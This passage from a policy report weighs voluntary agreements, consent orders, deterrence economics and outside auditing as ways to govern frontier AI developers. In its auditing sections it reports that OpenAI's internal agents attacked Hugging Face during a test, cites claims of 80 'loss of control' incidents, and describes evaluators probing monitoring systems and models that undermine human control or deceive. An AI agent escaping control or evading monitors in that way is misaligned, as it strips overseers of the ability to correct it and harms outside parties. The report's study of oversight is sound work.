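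The case supports negotiation backed by a credible threat. The commissioner demanded a better search code and got one in about three months, whereas the replacement standards took 18 months to come into force. But the commissioner knew what the weak codes lacked, because software for recognising known abuse images had existed for years. A regulator deciding whether to accept a code on testing for biological weapons would have much less to compare it with.

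### Terms for one suspected offender

A regulator can also negotiate with a single firm that it suspects of breaking the law. In a consent order, the firm accepts specific terms instead of fighting the case, usually without admitting anything. An enforceable undertaking is similar, but is a promise that a court can enforce.

The FTC's settlement with Facebook, now Meta, had terms similar to the Accord's. In November 2011 the agency accused Facebook of telling users that their information was private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook paid no fine but accepted an order, which became final in August 2012. The order banned the company from misleading users about privacy and required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

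The assessments did not work well. In 2015 Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Yet PwC, the assessor, found the company's privacy controls effective in its report covering 2015 to 2017. Journalists exposed the affair in 2018, and the FTC opened an investigation.

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the order. The new terms required the board to have an independent privacy committee, whose members Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. He also had to certify the company's compliance every quarter. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it shielded the company and its executives from further claims.

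Facebook had an outside checker from 2012 and a board committee after 2019, which correspond to the third and fourth layers of the Accord. But the arrangement was costly to ignore because the FTC could seek billions of dollars from Facebook for breaking an order, not because of the checker or the committee. An AI developer that neglects the Accord's four layers has not broken any order.

An undertaking can be much quicker. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the social network X to the High Court for using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's model Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended on 4 September, when X made the undertaking permanent. But the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful, so other developers learned little about what they could do. The regulator had to ask a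 European board for a general opinion on the question.

### How the backstops compare

| Arrangement | If a firm refuses | If it breaks the terms | Can the public read the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 review framework | Nothing under the order | Nothing under the order | Not by 10 September 2026 |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Bad publicity, and perhaps an FTC case for deception | Yes |
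| EU code | It must show that it meets the AI Act some other way | Investigation, and possibly a fine under the Act | Yes |
| Australian codes | A registered code applies anyway | A direction to comply, then penalties | Yes |
| FTC consent order | The FTC can pursue the original case | Fines, and often stricter terms | Yes |

### Does negotiation save time?

The American agreements were quick. The June order allowed 60 days for the review framework, and six companies and the president signed the Accord on the day they met. California took 19 months to pass SB 813, although the bill doesn't require an audit.

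But the Accord was quick partly because it left the hard questions for later. The companies still have to decide what counts as an adequate control and what an auditor should test. They have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which will also take time. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Accord does not protect the companies from these suits.

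The EU's experts took a little over nine months to produce a code that answers many of those questions, and they finished about ten weeks late. They could rely on an Act that had taken more than three years to pass. Negotiation seems to save time mainly in settling the detailed rules. A government that negotiates without passing a statute gets an agreement sooner but has little to enforce.

### What do officials learn?

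Through an agreement, officials might learn some of what developers know about their models, but the Accord does little to make this happen. The auditor and the internal team report to the company's board, and nobody has to report to the government.

The June framework improves on this by giving officials the chance to test a model themselves, but it covers only cyber abilities, and developers can decline to take part. The EU's code provides information more regularly, because signatories must report on each model before release. The reports still depend on what the company chose to test, and the Facebook case is a warning that officials can receive reassuring assessments for years.

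Developers also use negotiations to pursue their own interests. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model providers had attended special workshops with the drafters of the EU's code, while civil society groups had far less access. Between the second and third drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list. It is hard to prove that lobbying caused the change, but three of the four compulsory risks in the final code are mainly about catastrophes, and only the fourth, harmful manipulation, directly concerns diffuse harm.

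### Whose consent counts?

Terms can be harder for a developer to contest once it has agreed to them. A firm that accepts an FTC consent order gives up its right to challenge the order in court. LabMD, a medical laboratory, fought the FTC instead, and a court threw out the order against it as too vague. A developer that helped write its terms will also find it harder to claim they are unworkable.

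A company's consent means less when it can ignore what it agreed to. Meta refused the EU's code but signed the Accord, which carries no penalty for breaking it, though its objections to the code may have been sincere. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the code in full, but according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House and did not sign the Accord. So a government can't assume that weaker terms will persuade every company to sign.

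Weak terms may also change very little. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already had internal safety teams when they signed the Accord. The external auditor is the most likely of the four layers to be new, and the companies have defined its work the least. The Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

The people who might be harmed had no part in writing the Accord or the June framework, but the more enforceable arrangements gave them at least a limited role. Australian associations must publish a draft code and accept comments for at least 30 days, and the FTC normally invites public comment on a proposed consent order for 30 days. Commenters have less influence than a company that can refuse to sign, but they can point out a missing safeguard before the terms are final. In the Australian system, a regulator can act on such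 a complaint even if the industry disagrees.

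## Do firms have reason to comply when harms are diffuse?

A developer that has signed an agreement or come under a legal duty still has to decide whether to comply. Economists usually start by assuming a firm cares only about money, and ask when compliance would pay. Real firms also have other motives, but the calculation shows how much a government would have to rely on those other motives.

### What does it take to deter cheating?

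A firm that cares only about profit complies if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds its gain from cheating. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by secretly skipping some tests, with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. A $300 million penalty would cost it only $30 million on average, so it would cheat. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter it.

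Diffuse harm makes detection less likely because no victim complains. A bank customer who loses her savings will report the loss, but a voter who has read a hundred convincing lies may not know there is anything to report. The figures in the table are invented, and they assume a regulator that starts from the harm and traces it back to the developer.

| | Fraud with known victims | Disinformation |
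|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone notices the harm | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of tracing it to the developer's model | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of proving that the developer skipped the tests | 25% | 25% |
| Overall chance of detection | 10% | 0.5% |
| Penalty needed to deter a $50 million saving | $500 million | $10 billion |

A $10 billion penalty would be twice what Facebook paid in 2019 for violating its FTC order. Courts would probably refuse to impose it on a developer that had saved $50 million by not complying, and the developer would know that.

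A regulator can avoid the first two steps by punishing the skipped tests themselves, much as workplace inspectors can act before anyone is hurt. If an inspector had an even chance of noticing a skipped test, a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough to deter the developer. Deterring diffuse harm therefore depends on someone being able to see what happens inside the developer. This is harder for AI than for most products, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). Regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it. But outside researchers can't reproduce the largest models, and most of what governments know about them is what the companies have chosen to disclose.

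Raising the penalty can also deter honest developers from joining a voluntary scheme if regulators sometimes penalise them by mistake. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* works through this problem. It is a weak source, a draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on machine-written text, but the algebra is correct. Suppose an honest developer has a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful penalty. Cheating then adds only 8 percentage points to the risk of a penalty, so the penalty in the first example has to rise from $500 million to $625 million. An honest member would expect to lose $12.5 million to wrongful penalties, and would stay out unless membership was worth more than that. More accurate inspection would help with both problems.

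### How much will a firm do to avoid a law?

If a government has no penalty to impose yet, it can threaten to pass a law. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled such a threat in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator negotiates with a polluting firm, and both know that the legislature may impose a mandatory requirement if they fail to agree.

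Suppose the law would cost the firm $100 million and has a 20 per cent chance of passing. The expected cost of refusing to agree is then $20 million, so a firm that weighs only expected cost will spend at most $20 million on voluntary measures. If the chance rose to 60 per cent, the firm would spend up to $60 million.

The regulator may accept $20 million of effort, because its alternative is only a one-in-five chance of getting the law. The firm can start with the cheapest precautions, so the first $20 million may well buy more than a fifth of the safety that the law would have brought. Segerson and Miceli add that agreements can reduce compliance costs by giving firms more flexibility, and can save on administration. How much the firm does depends on which side has more bargaining power.

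The $20 million limit assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk. A firm that feared ruin might pay more to avoid a law. The limit also assumes that the firm keeps its side of the agreement, so the detection problem doesn't arise, and that the chance of the law is fixed. Real firms lobby to change that chance. If $5 million of lobbying cut it from 20 to 10 per cent, the most the firm would pay to avoid the law would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so the lobbying would save more than it cost.

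Diffuse harm weakens the threat of legislation too, because people who don't know they have been harmed won't campaign for a law. A dramatic incident such as the attack on Hugging Face can make legislation more likely, but legislators will probably aim the law at that kind of incident. Developers would then have more reason to contain their models but little more reason to worry about disinformation.

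### What if some firms leave the work to others?

Segerson and Miceli's model has only one firm. In an industry of several firms, each would prefer that the others make the effort needed to avoid legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that can avoid an emissions tax by meeting a joint target, and found that some firms still have an incentive to take part even though the rest benefit without doing so.

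Suppose the tax would cost each of five firms $20 million, and meeting the target would cost $45 million in total. Three firms can meet the target for $15 million each, less than the tax would cost them. None of the three gains by leaving, because the remaining two would have to pay $22.5 million each and would rather accept the tax. The agreement therefore holds even though the other two firms pay nothing.

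An agreement that only some firms follow works better for pollution than for AI. If three of five firms cut emissions enough to meet the target, it hardly matters that the other two did nothing. But if three AI developers test their models for biological risks and two don't, a terrorist can use one of the untested models. An agreement that covers most of the industry may therefore prevent well under half of the harm.

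Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when a government negotiates with a whole industry, the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If the same is true of AI, the developer that most dislikes regulation would largely set the terms of any agreement that the government wants every developer to sign.

### Can promises slow down a race?

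*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to model AI development as a race between two teams to dominate a market. A team that skips safety measures saves money and, in the main example, works 1.5 times as fast as one that pays for them. The first team to finish wins a very large prize, but if it skipped safety measures, it may suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

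If both teams are careless, they finish in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much per year of work if there is no disaster. Together, the teams do better by being careless if the chance of disaster is below about 33 per cent. But each team is tempted to take much larger risks, because a careless team that races a careful one takes the whole prize. Teams in the model tend to copy whatever has worked for others, which favours carelessness until the chance of disaster reaches about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, a range researchers call the dilemma zone, the teams race recklessly although both would be better off if neither did.

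Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other, before the race, that they will be careful. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team breaks its promise, its rival or an outside institution slows it down, but a team that never promised can be careless without punishment.

In the model, when punishment was not very efficient, these promises led to less carelessness in the dilemma zone than a rule that punished every careless team. Promises also avoided what the paper calls over-regulation, in which the threat of punishment makes teams careful even when the risk is low enough that they would be better off moving fast.

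This works partly because teams willing to promise become careless if their rival refuses, so refusing gives a team no head start. In real life, a cautious developer would have to drop its safeguards whenever a competitor wouldn't sign. The paper reports similar safety results for a variant in which these teams stay careful anyway, so its conclusion may not depend on this behaviour.

Two other assumptions matter more for diffuse harm. The first is that teams always find out when someone has broken a promise, so the model leaves out the problem of detection. The second is that a disaster harms only the careless team that causes it. The paper judges whether an outcome is good for society by adding up the gains of the teams in the race, which is why it can treat a 30 per cent chance of disaster as acceptable. Hardly anyone outside the race would accept that risk if the disaster were a pandemic.

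The model therefore supports promises backed by reliable detection of violations and real penalties, made by firms that would themselves be harmed by a disaster. The White House Accord has no penalties, and most of the harms that worry governments would fall on people outside the firms.

### How should a government pay private regulators?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, added detection to a similar race by modelling the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed, in which AI companies must use a private regulator. In their main example, a good regulator catches a careless company 60 per cent of the time. A bad one never catches it, but saves 1 unit of cost. Companies know which kind they have before they decide how careful to be.

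The government can pay a regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for each careless company it catches. But companies are careful when they face a good regulator, so a good regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Alternatively, the government can pay every regulator 1.2 units and take the money back from any that misses a careless company. The table shows a regulator's profit under each system if companies are careful only when they face a good regulator.

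| | Good regulator | Bad regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Payment that the government can take back | 0.2 | 0 |

Regulators stopped investing in good methods under bounties, and companies in the dilemma zone stayed careless. When the government could take payments back, many regulators invested in good methods and deterred carelessness, although some still cut corners.

But the government has to discover the careless companies that a bad regulator missed, and in the model it always does. In the example, a bad regulator would do better than a good one if the government discovered fewer than five-sixths of these companies. A payment of 2.4 units would lower this threshold to about 42 per cent, but even that would be hard to reach when the harm is diffuse. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently.

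The paper also gives an example about misinformation, which it calls purely illustrative. It assumes that the chance of a disaster from misinformation is around 50 per cent and that companies work about four times as fast if they ignore safety. The companies would then be better off taking the risk, so regulation is mostly excessive in the model. The paper considers this picture inaccurate because AI companies are unlikely to take account of the harm that misinformation does to citizens. Once harm to outsiders is large enough, for example a fifth as large as society's benefit from getting AI sooner, the case for regulation in the model becomes much stronger, and over-regulation is no longer an important concern.

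The Anh Han worked on both papers, and the second limits the conclusion of the first. Bova and colleagues still think voluntary agreements would be a useful addition to regulatory markets. But such agreements ignore harm to outsiders, so where that harm exists they can't replace government targets that apply to every company.

### Do people behave like the players in these models?

A recent experiment suggests that the models' sharp thresholds are unrealistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased the risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

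According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a standard version of the model for this game predicts unsafe choices 98.0 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, but only 1.9 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. The human players' choices did not differ significantly between these two groups, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict what they chose.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these findings. The players were also individuals in a simple game, not companies. If the patterns are real, a developer might respond more to a rival's visible carelessness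 than to a moderate change in its own risk.

Most of these models also assume that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that several AI systems may succeed side by side, and that developers sometimes cooperate on testing. If coming second is still profitable, developers have less reason to race.

### Why firms might comply anyway

Developers know their own models best, so they can often find a better safeguard than a rule would prescribe. Heavy punishment may only lead them to look for loopholes, while a developer that believes in its own safety policy may apply it to a danger lawmakers did not foresee.

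Cooperation can be profitable too. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) lists several ways firms may benefit from environmental agreements. A better reputation can raise demand for their products. They may also avoid the cost of public regulation, receive technical or financial help from the government, and share information and innovations with other participants.

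A good reputation is worth most if customers can judge what they are buying. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist that has an incentive to lower the environmental quality of its product in a single round. Over several rounds, it may keep quality high to build a reputation, but this depends on what consumers know.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that build products on someone else's AI model. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice may lose customers, so it will pay for a safer model. This gives the developer a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for the bad advice. The developer may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The travel agency also cares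 about safety only because mistakes cost it money, so it would have no such reason to pay for a model that was less useful to propagandists.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly. In the model, strong official punishment still makes safe development more attractive, and unsafe developers can persist when enforcement is weak.

Insurers that have to pay for a developer's accidents could also push it to be careful, by charging more or refusing coverage if its safeguards are poor. But they have no reason to charge more for harm that no victim can trace to a model.

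### Commitments as a trial run for law

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as a stage on the way to regulation. He argues that good rules are hard to write before anyone knows what works, but that governments can set broad goals, let companies try different methods, and then make the successful ones compulsory if too few companies adopt them. He compares this to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before those practices became the foundation of federal rules.

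A widely adopted commitment can influence what courts expect of developers in negligence cases. Existing laws may also cover the misuse of AI. When a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, the Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 law about automated calls. It fined the consultant $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million.

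The case suggests that harm to an election can sometimes be traced. But the calls went through a phone company whose duties the law already specified, and the AI's developer received neither fine. Thousands of false posts from anonymous accounts would have been much harder to trace.

Wildeford also sets out the case against relying on commitments. Companies can withdraw from them with few immediate consequences, and those that cut corners can gain an advantage over those that don't. The trial run also works only if society can learn from failure, as Pennsylvania did when it passed its first dam safety law after a dam in Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. But a failure of advanced AI could be too large to recover from, and AI is changing much faster than early aviation did. He therefore supports commitments as a first step but expects that binding rules will probably have to follow.

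The chance to test a safeguard before making it law is a good argument for negotiated commitments if someone measures the results. A government that can't tell whether a company used a promised safeguard, or whether it worked, learns very little about whether to require it by law. When harm is diffuse, a government may mistake the absence of complaints for success.

### What if the harm is more than a firm can pay for?

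Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would reject a safeguard that cost $200 million a year and removed the risk entirely, although the safeguard would prevent five times as much harm as it cost.

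A larger penalty would not help, because a bankrupt firm can't pay it. The threat has to come from a regulator that acts on poor precautions before the catastrophe. Some executives would buy the safeguard because they don't want to kill anyone, but in a race they might worry that a less scrupulous rival would overtake them.

Schuett and colleagues include this problem among their three reasons for not relying on self-regulation. First, developers' incentives differ from the public's, and the market will probably push them to spend too little on safety. Second, AI can harm outsiders, possibly by more than a developer could ever compensate. Third, democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society.

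### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of the disagreement between supporters and critics of voluntary compliance is about facts. They differ over how often outsiders would catch a broken promise, how much customers care about safety, how likely a law is to pass, and how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions. Inspections and company records could settle some of this. The probability of a catastrophe is also a factual question, but nobody can estimate it from past cases, and waiting for such cases could be disastrous.

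People who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about what to do. They may differ over how much risk to strangers is acceptable in return for earlier medical advances, or whether wrongly slowing a safe AI system is as bad as releasing a dangerous one. The models contain such judgements. Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses when they call a rule excessive, and Bova and colleagues reach a different answer when they also count other people's.

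Schuett and colleagues' third reason is also mainly about values. Even if developers kept every promise, they would still have chosen what to promise, which would not satisfy someone who wants voters or their representatives to make that choice. A supporter of voluntary agreements can reply that an elected government negotiates them and the legislature can still step in. This reply is stronger for Australia's codes, which the public can comment on and a regulator can reject, than for an American testing framework that the government has kept secret.

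## Can outside auditors learn enough to judge a developer?

An inspector can punish a skipped safety test only after finding out that the developer skipped it. Most current proposals give outside auditors at least part of the job of finding out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as a rigorous check by a third party that can see non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and judges its practices against relevant standards. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that conduct or promote such checks, so they have an interest in the demand for them. They nonetheless say openly that today's checks can establish little.

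### What an auditor needs to see

Suppose a developer claims that its AI agents can't attack another company's computers without its staff noticing and stopping them. The table shows how each kind of access would help an auditor test this claim.

| What the auditor sees | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | Whether standard tests bring out an ability to hack | Abilities that only more skilful testing would bring out, or anything about unreleased models |
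| Internal models, including versions without safeguards | How much damage an agent could do if the safeguards failed | Whether the developer has other models that it hasn't mentioned |
| Training and test records | Whether training rewarded hacking, and whether the developer left out bad results | Anything the developer withheld or never recorded |
| Security controls and monitoring | Gaps that an agent or a thief could use | Gaps that open when the developer next changes the system |
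| Staff | Whether people follow the written rules, and where they cut corners | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Incident logs | Past escapes and near misses | Incidents that nobody noticed |

An auditor can correctly assess the part of a company it examined and still misjudge the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The best-known product may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. A developer may give a model a new tool or relax a filter after the audit, so the result no longer applies. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software lets it take a long series of actions. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

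The attack on Hugging Face shows why internal access matters, because it began with OpenAI's internal agents during a test. An auditor who had tested only the company's public products would have had little chance of foreseeing it. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, an auditor could learn a great deal from the company's incident records.

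Auditors also need time to read what they are given. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, and they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI.)

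Deliberate concealment is the hardest problem. One partial remedy is compute accounting, which compares the work a developer's chips could have done with the work its records show. If the records show only 70 per cent, the auditor can ask whether the rest included an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. But they admit that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that for now auditors will mostly have to trust what companies tell them about their use of compute.

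### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
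| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the internal workings of key models, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
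| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it had tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers would learn little from this about the rest of the company. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and might confirm that the company had followed its rules for releasing the model. It would also check that the model it examined was the one customers were using.

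AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who assumes the developer will cheat whenever it can. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. The authors think it might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, or for domestic regulation if AI becomes dangerous enough.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

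The cost estimates are loose, as the authors say, but cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For a developer with revenue of $500 million a year, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Skilled auditors and the developer's cooperation are much harder to obtain than the money.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer can, but a few had more access. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

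METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a wider scope, assessing whole companies instead of single products. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment was closer to AAL-2 in some respects, but METR still relied partly on information that the companies chose to share, and the companies had to approve the release of anything non-public.

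### What became of the September pledges?

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

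On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

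On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

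OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't known about, which is good evidence that outsiders can add something. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators weren't free to say where OpenAI had removed material.

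OpenAI announced its larger programme with four organisations on 16 November. It said the programme also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for an external auditor. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information |
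| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, with six staff for four months | OpenAI selects which employees it can speak to freely |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with a separate study of monitoring planned | The first phase covers only that run |
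| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which is useful because readers will at least know that a gap exists.

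Critics object that this is not the access Altman promised. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes, rightly judging by the published terms, that the programme falls short of the pledge. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the promised access, although an auditor at AAL-3 would also need to be able to examine the model architecture.

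Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an auditor will learn less from interviews if staff think speaking candidly could get them fired.

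### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor with excellent access may still write a lenient report to keep a client. California's independence rules let developers pay their auditors, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Two studies of pollution testing suggest that leniency remains a serious problem under a rule like this.

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half were randomly assigned to a new auditing system, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

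Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements to check whether the auditors had told the truth. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of this reduction came from the worst polluters.

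The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to the way they are chosen, paid and checked. It is weaker evidence about which change mattered most, because the plants received all the changes together.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition makes testers more lenient, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Drivers could choose their garage, and the state restricted the price, so garages had few ways to compete. Garages with more rivals nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

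The study was observational, so garages in crowded areas may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. But the lost customers support the explanation that garages pass dirty cars to keep business. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets could have the same problem, because private regulators would compete for developers' business.

Frontier AI auditors have far fewer potential clients than auditors in either of these markets, which makes the pressure on them worse. A garage that fails one car risks losing a tiny part of its income, whereas an auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth if one left. Limiting the share of income an auditor can earn from any one client would not help much unless the auditor could find other work, because with five equal clients the limit could not be lower than 20 per cent.

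A central fund would transfer more easily. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from an American advocacy group, would have developers pay all examination fees into a fund run by the regulator. It would also cap auditors' dependence on any one developer, rotate them periodically and restrict their moves to and from the companies they examine. If a private auditing market matured, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

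Assigning auditors at random is harder in AI because there are few of them and each has a speciality. Gujarat's auditors all took similar measurements, but an expert in biological weapons can't easily replace one who studies deception by models. Repeating an audit is also harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. They should still agree on whether the developer ran a test on a particular date.

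The central fund also leaves developers in control of access. A nonprofit that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to enter the building, so it has a reason not to offend the company.

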